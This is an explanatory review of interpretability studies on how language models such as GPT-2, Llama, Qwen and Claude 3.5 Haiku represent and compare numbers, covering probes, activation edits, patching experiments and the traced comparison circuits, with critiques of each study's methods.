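This mixture could lead to wrong decisions. In one test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a 785 parts per million target concentration of a chemical. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with more matching digits in about 37% of such questions, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. The digit circles might explain the influence of edit distance, because changing one digit would change the position on only one circle, whether the digit stands for units or hundreds.

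### How a curve can keep an order

On a curve, one item can be further along the scale than another and yet closer in space. A small helix shows how. Let the state for the number n be

h(n) = (n/10, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The numbers 10, 15 and 20 then have the states (1, 1, 0), (1.5, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The first coordinate increases with the number, so a linear probe could rank them perfectly. But the distance from 10 to 15 is 2.06, and from 10 to 20 it is only 1, because 10 and 20 are at the same point on the circle. Measured by distance, 10 is therefore more similar to 20 than to 15.

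More generally, a direction w preserves the order if w·h(n) increases at every step along the curve, however much the curve bends in other directions. A successful linear probe therefore does not show that the items lie on a line.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, represents the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay on a winding curve, and their positions along it had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. Distances along the curve closely followed differences in log(2019 − year) rather than the number of years between points. On that scale, 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as 1900 to 1909. If GPT-2 compares years by their position along this curve, it should confuse early years more often than recent ones. Modell and colleagues scaled all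 the vectors to the same length, which would bend even a straight line into an arc, but this alone would not produce the further twists they found.

They also explain that a curve could let a model detect whether a year falls within a range. On a straight scale, a linear readout can detect that a year is later than 1914, but not that it lies between 1914 and 1918, because the readout can only rise or only fall along the line. If the curve has one dimension for the year z and another for z², the model can compute (z − 1914)(1918 − z) as a weighted sum of the two plus a constant, which is positive only between those years. The model can still read the order of the years from the dimension for z.

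Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more tightly curved scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where lines will end in text of limited width, the model counts the characters since the last line break and compares the count with the line width. When the researchers averaged the model's internal states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and describing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe still recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² alone doesn't show that a scale is straight.

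Ten internal features marked overlapping stretches of this curve. One responded to counts between about 35 and 55, and the next to counts between about 45 and 65. The stretches grew wider as the count rose, much as Weber's law would predict. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would take up too much space.

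They also showed that the model uses the curve. In one prompt where the count was 42, replacing the six-dimensional part of the state with its average for another count changed whether the model ended the line. Removing those six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions.

### Which disagreements come from method

Some of the conflict is about the meaning of "linear". Zhu and colleagues claim that models encode numbers linearly, but their probes predicted the logarithm of each number. Their result is therefore compatible with logarithmic spacing along a straight direction, although Cacioli contrasts their claim with that spacing.

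The choice of numbers also matters. In Cacioli's set, every number above 9 except 15 ends in zero. On the small helix above, the numbers ending in zero would all be at the same point on the circle, so only the straight component would separate them. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the smooth scales fitted badly, which they did not. Kantamneni and Tegmark used every number from 0 to 99, so the last digit varied across the whole range and they could detect the circles.

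The studies also score their probes differently. Kadlčík and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the exact number. Arithmetic requires that precision, but a probe without it can still compare numbers almost perfectly. Suppose a linear probe's estimates for numbers from 0 to 999 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. Rounding the estimates would give the exact number only about 13% of the time, but they would put about 99.7% of random pairs in the right order.

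One conflict is harder to attribute to differences in method, because both studies tested the comparisons themselves. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differed in a single digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. On either a linear or a logarithmic scale, 121 and 521 should be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 125, so the hundreds pairs should have produced the fewest errors. Yet in Cacioli's test, the instruction-tuned version of the same model did better at larger ratios.

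The formats may explain this. A model can compare two numerals digit by digit, but it can't compare "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" that way until it has worked out their values. Cacioli's results for numerals can't show whether format is the reason, because Llama got 99.9% of the numeral pairs right, leaving almost no errors to analyse. A better test would give one model the same pairs in both formats, with questions hard enough to produce errors in each.

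When comparing the lengths of two rivers, a model could recall both lengths as numerals and compare them digit by digit, even though the rivers' names contain no digits. Misreading a leading digit could then reverse the order of two rivers with very different lengths, which noise on a smooth scale would rarely do.

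## Changing one item's magnitude and watching the comparison

Editing a model's representation of one item's magnitude tests whether the model uses that magnitude in comparisons. Karl Popper was born in 1902, Hannah Arendt in 1906 and Noam Chomsky in 1928. If a model compares stored birth years, changing Popper's to about 1910 should make the model place him after Arendt but still before Chomsky. The test works whether the model's scale is straight, compressed or curved, as long as the edit moves Popper along it.

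### Moving a stated birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) developed this kind of edit for questions about one item, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They studied four open models (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B) and six attributes (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude). For each attribute, they took 1,000 well-known people or places from Wikidata. They recorded each model's answer and its internal state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

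To find a direction to edit, they used partial least squares, a form of regression that builds its prediction from a few directions instead of thousands of separate weights. Apart from scaling, the first direction for birth years is

v₁ = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(hᵢ − h̄)

where hᵢ is the state for person i, yᵢ is the birth year and the bars mark averages. People born later than average count positively and people born earlier count negatively, with more weight for those further from the average. The sum points in the direction along which states and years vary together most. The method then removes what this direction accounts for and repeats the calculation on the remainder to get a second direction, and so on. A final regression predicts the year from a state's position along each direction. Heinzerling and Inui call these directions components, and they fitted them to the years the model stated, whether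 or not those were correct.

In Llama 2 13B, R² reached 0.91 for birth year with seven components. It was between 0.79 and 0.84 for the other attributes except elevation, where it was 0.43. Two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best R² for every model and attribute. A single component did much worse, reaching less than 60% of the best R² for birth year in Llama 2 13B.

Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of one direction to the states of 100 new people or places, in 80 steps that covered the range they had seen in the training items. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made at one point. With the fifth component, Llama 2 13B gave these birth years for Popper:

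| Edit weight | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth year | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 |

The stated year never fell as the edit grew, but it rose in jumps and moved much further above the unedited answer than below it. Edits along the first component had less orderly effects, and one gave 1619 as Popper's birth year. For the population of Zittau, a German town, edits along the first component changed the answer from 40,000 to as low as 12,000 and as high as 7.5 billion.

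Across items, Heinzerling and Inui measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the value the model stated. In Llama 2 13B it averaged 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest attribute to predict from the states yet one of the easiest to raise or lower by editing, so a probe's accuracy does not reliably predict how well an edit will work.

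The edits also changed attributes they did not target. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the death year that the model stated, with a correlation of 0.68. That change may be partly correct, since people born later usually die later, but edits also changed less closely related attributes. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted attribute and 0.53 for the others. The gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model, at 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions encode something like "small" and "large" in general, which the model turns into a year or a population depending on the question.

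### Whether the answer moves by the right amount

A rank correlation shows that the stated year rose with the edit, but not whether it rose by as much as it should have. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the birth-year data with a definite target for every edit. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "Karl Popper was born in 19", so that the next digit was the decade. They then copied one person's position along a direction v, of length 1, into another person's state:

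h(a) ← h(a) + (v·h(b) − v·h(a))v

If the model reads birth year from v, it should now give b's decade for person a. Emneby and colleagues averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and took the squared distance between that average and b's decade. Without any edit, the mean of this squared error was 13.7.

A regression probe fitted without a penalty on large weights predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping positions along its direction left the error at 13.7. The error fell to 7.1 with a ridge probe whose penalty was chosen to make the edits work best, and to 6.4 with a direction trained to make the swaps succeed.

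Halving the error is a modest result. The expected squared difference between two randomly chosen people's birth decades is twice the variance, so an edit that moved every answer to the average decade would also roughly halve the error. Moving each answer 28% of the way towards the right decade would have about the same effect. Emneby and colleagues consider the ridge direction mostly faithful to birth year, but acknowledge that it gives only partial control.

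They also explain why the unpenalised probe fails. Take the principal directions, along which the states vary independently of one another. For n people, the weight that a probe gives one of them is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between birth year and position along that direction, s² is the variance of the states along it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Directions that the model doesn't use still have a small covariance with birth year by chance. Without a penalty, a tiny variance in the denominator turns this into a large weight, so the probe ends up pointing mostly along directions that hardly affect the output.

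When λ is very large, the denominator is nearly the same everywhere and the weights depend only on covariance. If the states have not been rescaled, the probe's direction is then the same as the first direction in partial least squares. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the edits worked best at an intermediate penalty and got worse beyond it. This suggests that the first component is often not the best direction to push along, and it was not the best for Popper.

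### Carrying the edit over to comparisons

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model's answer to "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" depends on where the two lie along such a direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues, including Heinzerling and Inui, took up that question. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of three models, using birth year, death year and latitude for Llama-3-8B and only birth year for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

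They first asked the model for each value separately and kept only the people and places it got right. They then made 5,000 yes-or-no questions from these, such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They tried ten wordings for each task, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best one.

| Model and attribute | Stating the value | Comparing two items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, birth year | 72.3 | 75.6 |
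| Llama-3-8B, death year | 67.0 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, latitude | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B, birth year | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, birth year | 40.8 | 58.1 |

The comparisons included only items whose values the model could state, so a model that compared those values would have been right nearly every time. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 10% with four of the ten wordings. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably didn't reply in the required form most of the time.

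El-Shangiti and colleagues then fitted partial least squares with five components to the states at the last token of each name, using only comparisons the model had answered correctly. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three attributes in Llama and for birth year in the other two models. They edited the second name's state by shifting it along the first component, one layer at a time.

For birth and death years in Llama, the push changed clearly more answers than pushes in random directions did. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, it peaked around layer 11 and was gone by about layer 16. In Qwen2.5, it peaked twice, around layers 3 and 12, then stopped abruptly at about layer 16.

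By the middle layers, the model may have already copied what it needs from the second name to later tokens, so changing the name's state no longer matters. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth* (2026) reports a similar pattern for calculations with months, days and clock times. Editing information about the input had larger effects in earlier layers, while editing information about the output had larger effects in later ones. The disappearance of the effect is therefore not evidence against a stored magnitude.

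For latitude, the push did little better than pushes in random directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that this direction may not matter for latitude, or that the result reflects the model's near-random answers. The near-random answers would be enough to explain the result. If a model compares correctly on some questions and guesses on the rest, an accuracy of 75.6% means that it compares on about 51% of them, and an accuracy of 56% means about 12%, so even a perfect edit would have few latitude answers to change. Using a single component may also have weakened the effect, since one component gave less than half of the best R² for latitude in all four models that Heinzerling and Inui studied.

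### What a changed answer can mean

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models first extract a value for each item and then use those values to answer. Their measure of the edit's effect doesn't establish this, because it counts every changed answer, whether or not the change is in the predicted direction. Suppose the edit makes Messi's internal birth year later. If the model uses this value, its answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" can change only from no to yes. If yes and no are equally common, even a very large edit should therefore change at most half of the answers. An edit that only damaged the model could change answers in both directions and produce the same measured effect. Accuracy can't separate the two cases either, because any change to an originally correct answer is an error.

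An intervention can also have opposite effects at different layers. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), pushing Llama-3-8B-Instruct along a direction for a category of numbers increased the model's confidence at layer 5 but decreased it at layer 8. Counting changed answers would provide evidence that the direction matters at both layers, but wouldn't show that its effects are opposite.

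The size of the push is a further problem. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the scaling factor α and that they did not fully explore this dependence. A small push may change nothing, while a very large one may move the state far outside its normal range. Testing only one size makes it hard to tell whether the model responded to a new birth year or to a state it would never normally produce.

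Random directions only partly control for this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a random push hardly moves a state along any particular meaningful direction. If pushing along the fitted direction has a larger effect, that shows the direction matters more than most, but not that it represents birth year. A stricter control would push along a direction for another attribute, such as fame or latitude, by an amount equally typical of natural states. That push might well change some answers about birth years too, given the side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found.

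Using the second name's token creates another difficulty, because by then the model has seen both people and may already have begun to compare them. In randomly chosen pairs, the later the second person's birth year, the more likely the first person was born earlier. If birth years are evenly spread, the second person's year correlates with the correct answer at about 0.58. A regression fitted to birth years at that token could therefore find a direction that partly encodes the answer. Pushing along that part would change the outcome of the comparison without changing the birth year that went into it.

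### One edit tested against many partners

Editing the first name avoids this last problem, because the model has not yet read the second. It also allows a much stronger test. In "Was Popper born before Arendt?" and "Was Popper born before Chomsky?", the state at "Popper" is exactly the same, so an experimenter can make one edit and follow it with any number of partners. If the model compares birth years, its answers should change as follows:

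| Popper's edited birth year | Before Einstein (1879)? | Before Arendt (1906)? | Before Turing (1912)? | Before Chomsky (1928)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1872 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1902 (no edit) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1909 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1920 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 1940 | No | No | No | No |

Each column should switch once, and the partners should switch in order of their birth years. Answers near the switching point will be noisy, so it is better to measure the probability of each answer. With the same normal noise as before, Popper as a and a partner as b,

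P(yes) = Φ((m(b) − m(a) − δ)/σ)

where δ is how far the edit moves Popper. Plotted against the partners' birth years, this probability is an S-shaped curve. A successful edit slides the curve sideways by δ. Damage to the model instead makes it flatter, because it adds noise and so increases σ. Repeating the test at several sizes of edit, called a dose-response curve, would show whether δ grows steadily with the push.

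A push that only made the model more likely to answer no could produce a similar table, probably changing the closest comparisons first because the model is least confident about them. Changing the question from "before" to "after" distinguishes the two explanations. If the push makes the model represent Popper's birth year as later, it should now produce more yes answers, whereas a general preference for no would still produce more noes.

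The experimenter could also apply the same edit to the question "In what year was Popper born?" If the model now answers 1920, it should also place him after Turing and before Chomsky in comparisons. If the edit changes the stated year but not the comparisons, the model probably uses different information for the two tasks. This would directly test whether the mismatch between stated values and comparisons comes from separate magnitudes.

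Setting the sizes of the changes and the predictions before the experiment would prevent researchers from picking whichever size changes the most answers. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers models prefer when several are acceptable, recorded predictions and criteria internally before some of its runs and labels exploratory analyses separately.

Two studies of numbers used parts of this design. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli applied pushes of four sizes to 200 comparison prompts. The effect at layer 5 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small, but it had the predicted sign and grew steadily with the size of the push. This experiment followed up a preregistered test on ordinary numerals that failed in both main models. Cacioli attributes the failure to the models' near-perfect accuracy, which left little room for a push to change the answers.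 Russin and colleagues instead erased a direction in Qwen3-32B. Erasure can show that comparisons need a direction, but it gives no prediction about where a shifted item should end up.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and patched in states from a run with a different first number. When the prompt contained 3 and 10 and the patched states came from a run with 60 in place of 3, the model answered 3. The patch had made the first number count as larger, though the model still copied its digits from the prompt. They scored a patch as successful only if it produced the predicted answer, so other changes to the answer didn't count.

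Hindupur and colleagues also moved a state around a plane with one direction for each number. The probability that the model chose the first number changed along lines nearly parallel to the boundary between "first is larger" and "second is larger". The push needed to reverse an answer therefore depended on both numbers, as the edit needed to reverse an answer about Popper should depend on his partner's birth year. But the prompt supplied both numbers, so the model didn't have to recall either one. None of these studies edits one person's recalled birth year and tests it against many partners.

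## How a model compares two numbers, step by step

If shifting a magnitude changes a model's answer, the model uses that magnitude, but this doesn't show how the model gets one answer from two magnitudes. Researchers study that by tracing the computation through individual attention heads and neurons. The most detailed tracing so far has been for numbers given in the prompt, rather than numbers the model has to recall.

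### The end year of a war in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply the last two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to years after the start year, minus the total for all other two-digit endings. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, where 100% is a perfect score.

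They looked for the parts responsible using path patching, a form of activation patching. It changes the input to one component and limits the effect of that change to one route to the output. The replacement input came from the same prompt with a start year ending in 01. If a component matters for the comparison, it should then push the output toward every year after 01, including wrong ones such as 1720, and the score should fall.

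This method identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of the last four layers, 8 to 11. When only these parts received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6%.

The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year and copy them to the end of the prompt. There, the MLPs of layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all years above 32, and the MLP of layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next fifty years. The MLP of layer 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs.

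A neuron always adds the same vector and varies only its strength, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes. But when Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important of layer 10's 3,072 neurons, the sum had a rough cutoff at the right year. With 100 or 200 neurons, the cutoff was sharper.

They also found that the internal states entering these MLPs were arranged in order of start year, as if along a scale. But removing the dimensions that contained this arrangement hardly affected the score, and removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered it only to 64.7%. They concluded that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally", so the arrangement might play no part in the comparison.

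The MLPs could instead work as a lookup table that lists the later years for each start year. GPT-2's mistakes are also evidence against a general ability to compare. Given the year a war ended and prompted for the year it started, the model still predicts a later year, using the same circuit.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

A more systematic test of an explanation is to write it as a small algorithm and check whether the network responds to edits as the algorithm would. The algorithm has intermediate variables, such as "the magnitude of the first number". An experimenter patches the part of the network's state that supposedly holds one of these variables from a source run into a base run. The algorithm predicts the output after this swap, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction.

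Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the main difficulty with a tiny network. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

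Suppose an experimenter guesses that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Copying h₁ from the source should set p to 1 and change the answer to yes. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source and h₂ is 0.94 in the base. Their sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays no. Of the 32 possible swaps, this one and its mirror image fail, giving an accuracy of 93.75%.

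The network keeps p and q separate, but not in h₁ and h₂ individually. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p exactly, and swaps along that direction always work.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. It starts with an arbitrary direction v, swaps the component along v between two runs, and measures how likely the network is to produce the predicted output. It then adjusts v to make that output more likely, and repeats this over many pairs of prompts without changing the network. Emneby and colleagues used the same swap to move people's birth decades. The search can also look for several directions at once.

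*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of distributed alignment search to the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. The model had to say whether a price lay between two bounds. One candidate algorithm checks separately whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. Another measures the price's distance from the midpoint. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 85% for the separate checks, matching the model's own accuracy on the task, and peaked at around 72% for the midpoint algorithm. Random directions gave about 50% and 60% for the two algorithms, respectively.

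This supports the separate checks, but doesn't show how the model carries out each one. Even a perfect score can mislead about what a set of directions represents. Geiger and colleagues found a part of a language model's state that passed every test for representing the relation between two words, such as "a dog is a mammal". Closer inspection showed that it held the two words separately, and later parts of the network computed the relation. A linear probe can mislead in the same way if it does the comparing itself.

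### Following 60 and 10 through Qwen

Hindupur and colleagues traced a comparison through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,584-dimensional internal states. In each prompt, they gave the model one solved example and then asked for the maximum of two numbers. The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers, so they did not need to exclude any questions.

Suppose the numbers are 60 and 10. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so the whole of 60 is first available at its second digit. At that token, the state after layer 13 holds the magnitude of 60 along a direction u. All the numbers lay on a curve when plotted together, but patching along u alone was enough to change the model's answer.

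At the last digit of 10, the state holds the magnitude of 10 along another direction, v₂. An attention head in layer 14, number 14 of 28, then attends from this token back to 60. It does so whatever the two numbers are. The head copies the magnitude of 60 to the token of the second number and writes it along a new direction, v₁. The relevant part of the state there is now the sum

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

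where y₁ is 60, y₂ is 10, and f₁ and f₂ are the functions that turn a number into a position along each direction. They rise with the number but are not straight lines, and the researchers summarise similar curves with logarithms.

Changing direction from u to v₁ keeps the two magnitudes separate. The directions u and v₂ overlap a lot, so adding the magnitude of 60 along u would partly mix it with the magnitude of 10. But v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. Each pair of numbers therefore has its own point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is larger.

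MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then turn the position on this plane into an answer. Qwen's neurons multiply two weighted sums of the state, p and q, and their activation is

pσ(p)q

where σ(p) rises from 0 to 1 as p increases. If p is well below zero, the neuron is almost silent. If p is well above zero, its activation is roughly pq. A neuron of this kind can respond to one part of the plane and ignore the rest.

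In layer 14, six neurons matter most. Some compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others mark a range, such as pairs that are close together. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Across the whole range, they respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it isn't. They write to a single direction in the state after layer 15, and the value along that direction is one of two. For 60 and 10, it indicates that the first number is larger.

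A straight line already separates the two cases. One possible reason the model still needs local comparisons is that a weighted sum gives a graded result. On a logarithmic scale, 60 is almost ten times as far from 10 as from 50, but the answer should be equally definite for both pairs. Neurons that cover different ranges can even out this difference.

Hindupur and colleagues chose the twelve neurons from the 37,888 in the two layers. They estimated how much each neuron contributed when a patch changed the first number, and again when it changed the second. The twelve were in the top twenty both times. Holding these neurons at their unpatched values made patches on the plane much less effective.

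### Why the patched model answers 3

The main evidence for these steps comes from patching. In the earlier example, a patch from the prompt with 60 and 10 made the model answer 3 to a prompt with 3 and 10.

This answer makes sense if the model identifies which position holds the maximum and then copies the digits from that position. If the model instead passed on the value of the maximum, it should have answered 60.

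The table shows the two prompts and the patched run. For illustration, it uses natural logarithms for both functions, f₁ and f₂, though their exact form in the model is different.

| Step | 60 and 10 | 3 and 10 | 3 and 10, patched along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, along u | 4.09 | 1.10 | 4.09 |
| Copied first number, along v₁ | 4.09 | 1.10 | 4.09 |
| Second number, along v₂ | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
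| Answer direction | First | Second | First |
| Digits at that position | 60 | 10 | 3 |

The scored prompts used only two-digit numbers. In one of them, the source numbers were 70 and 55 and the base numbers were 33 and 55. Patching along u changed the answer from 55 to 33.

A patch counts as successful only if the model outputs the smaller number in the prompt, so a patch that just copied the larger number across would fail. Success by chance is also rare, because a patch that scrambles the model would have to produce one particular wrong digit, whereas on a yes-or-no question it might produce the predicted answer half the time.

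The next table gives interchange intervention accuracy on 400 prompt pairs not used to fit the directions. The source prompt has a different first number in one column and a different second number in the other. Dashes mark untested combinations.

| What the patch replaces | Token and layer | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction u | First number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
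| Whole state | First number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Direction v₂ | Second number, layer 13 | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Whole state | Second number, layer 13 | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Direction v₁ | Output of the copying head, layer 14 | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Direction v₁ | Second number, layer 14 before the MLP | 71.0% | – |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ | Second number, layer 14 before the MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state | Second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
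| Answer direction | Second number, after layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.5% |

These figures distinguish magnitude directions from the answer direction. Patching along v₂ works only when the second number differs, as expected if v₂ holds that number's magnitude. If v₂ held the result of the comparison, patching along it would also work when only the first number differs, as it does for the direction in layer 15.

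Information about the first number reaches the second number's token in layer 14. Replacing that token's whole state with the state from a prompt that differs only in the first number has no effect after layer 13, but works 82.5% of the time after layer 14. The copying head probably isn't the only route, because patching v₁ in its output works less often than patching v₁ in the combined state.

A side effect of whole-state patches confirms how the model produces its answer. When the source numbers were 55 and 70 and the base numbers were 55 and 33, the model answered 30. The 3 came from the prompt, but the patch had overwritten the last digit's token with the 0 from 70. The 98.0% in the table includes such mixtures as successes because it is based only on the first digit. When the whole number must match, the figure drops to 11.5%, whereas the figure for v₂ barely changes.

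Hindupur and colleagues used the main axis of variation among the states as v₂ because distributed alignment search, when run at the second number, returned a direction that partly encoded which number was larger. The edits by El-Shangiti and colleagues at the second person's name have the same problem.

### Flags for the largest number so far

Hindupur and colleagues found that when Qwen reads three numbers, it makes a comparison at each new number rather than waiting until it has read them all. It records whether the new number is the largest so far and stores the result, which they call a flag, along a single direction in layer 15.

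| Numbers | Flag at second number | Flag at third number | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10, 30 | Off | Off | 60 |
| 12, 47, 30 | On | Off | 47 |
| 12, 47, 80 | On | On | 80 |

The last number with its flag on is always the maximum, and if no flag is on, the first number is the maximum. This rule would work for a list of any length. The researchers suggest that the model checks the flags backwards from the end of the list, but they have not shown that it does.

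The model compares a third number much as it compares a pair. Two heads in layer 14 copy the earlier magnitudes to the third number's token, where each of the three magnitudes has its own direction. MLP neurons then compare them within local ranges. Patching the second number's magnitude at this token has little effect, presumably because the model has already compared the first two numbers at the second number's token. After the last number, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum, and the state there represents that position in two dimensions.

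The evidence here is weaker than for pairs. Single patches seldom changed the answer, so interchange intervention accuracy was too low to be useful. The researchers instead measured position recovery:

(D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

D is the model's score for the number the patch should make it name, minus its score for the correct answer to the base prompt. A positive value shows that the patch pushed the model towards the predicted answer, even if the model didn't give it. The flags and the two dimensions in layer 20 all had this effect, and the two dimensions had as much effect as that layer's whole state.

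### How far the Qwen result goes

In the table for pairs, patching along u at the first number works 94.0% of the time, but replacing the whole state at the same token works only 7.2% of the time. The 7.2% is hard to reconcile with the other scores. The whole-state patch changes the component along u by exactly the same amount, so other parts of the state must cancel most of its effect. Overwriting the digits doesn't seem to explain the low score, because the whole-state patch at the second number scored 98.0% on the same measure. Hindupur and colleagues treat whole-state patches as a reference, not an upper limit.

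The search may have found a shortcut, a direction along which a swap changes the answer although the model doesn't normally use it that way. This can happen because training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The same problem may affect v₁. Only 81% of that vector's length lies in directions the copying head can write to, so swapping along v₁ adds something to the state that the head itself never adds.

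To reduce the risk, they used 128 examples, because a search with only 16 reached 100% on those examples but 68.8% on new ones. They also ran a second search from a different starting point, and it found almost the same u, with a cosine of 0.99. This rules out an accident of the starting point, but both searches could have found the same shortcut.

The evidence for the plane of v₁ and v₂ is stronger. Patching the plane works almost as often as replacing the whole state after layer 14, so the patch's effect isn't suspiciously large. In the test described earlier, moving a state around the plane also changed the answers as predicted. The identified heads and neurons fit the same account.

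The choice of numbers limits what the experiments can show about the directions. All the patching examples for pairs used two-digit numbers at least ten apart, so the first digit alone was enough to decide every comparison. The experiments don't show whether the model would handle 42 and 47 in the same way. It answers such pairs correctly, but it might need separate information about the last digits, such as the digit circles that Levy and Geva found in other models. For three-digit numbers, Hindupur and colleagues repeated only the analysis of single magnitudes, and two searches for u agreed less well, with a cosine of 0.82.

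Because all the questions asked for the maximum, the answer direction could represent either "the first number is larger" or "the first number is the one to name". Asking for the minimum would separate the two. For 60 and 10, the direction's value should stay the same across both questions if it represents which number is larger, and switch if it represents which number to name. The direction may also be less general than its name suggests, since the one fitted to changes in the first number worked only 65.5% of the time for changes in the second.

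The patches show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but Qwen might still compare numbers correctly without them by using other heads and neurons. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs these directions, and they studied only one model.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses attention heads to compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. In Qwen, MLP neurons make the comparison, and the copying head attends to the first number regardless of its value. In Claude, certain heads rotate the curved representation of the character count so that it lines up with the representation of a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the count is just below the width. Several heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and their combined output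 gives the number of characters left.

A single straight direction for each number would not be enough to detect when the count is close to the width. Attention scores depend on dot products, and the dot product would then be the count times the width, which keeps growing rather than peaking when the two are nearly equal. Claude's next step, which is more like Qwen's, compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. The model holds these in nearly perpendicular parts of its state, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, one such boundary ranked a place where the line should end above a place where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

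### Attributes that a model has to recall

None of these models had to recall the quantities it compared. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue et al., 2024) traced how a model compares values it has recalled, but the model was a small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts.

Their network had eight layers and learned about 1,000 entities, each with a value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age. The training data stated all these values, along with many comparisons such as "in age, the first is younger than the second". A tenth of the values, chosen at random, were never used in a training comparison. When training continued long after the network had learned the training facts, it became able to compare two entities by these values too. It can't have memorised the answers, because no training comparison involved either entity on that attribute.

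Wang and colleagues located the steps by replacing internal states with states from runs with a different entity or attribute. They also translated each state into its highest-scoring tokens. By layer 5, the state at each entity's token held that entity's value. The later layers compared the two values and produced the answer "younger", "older" or "contemporary". Early in training, the connection from the first entity's value to the answer was much weaker, which suggests that the network began by memorising pairs and later switched to comparing values.

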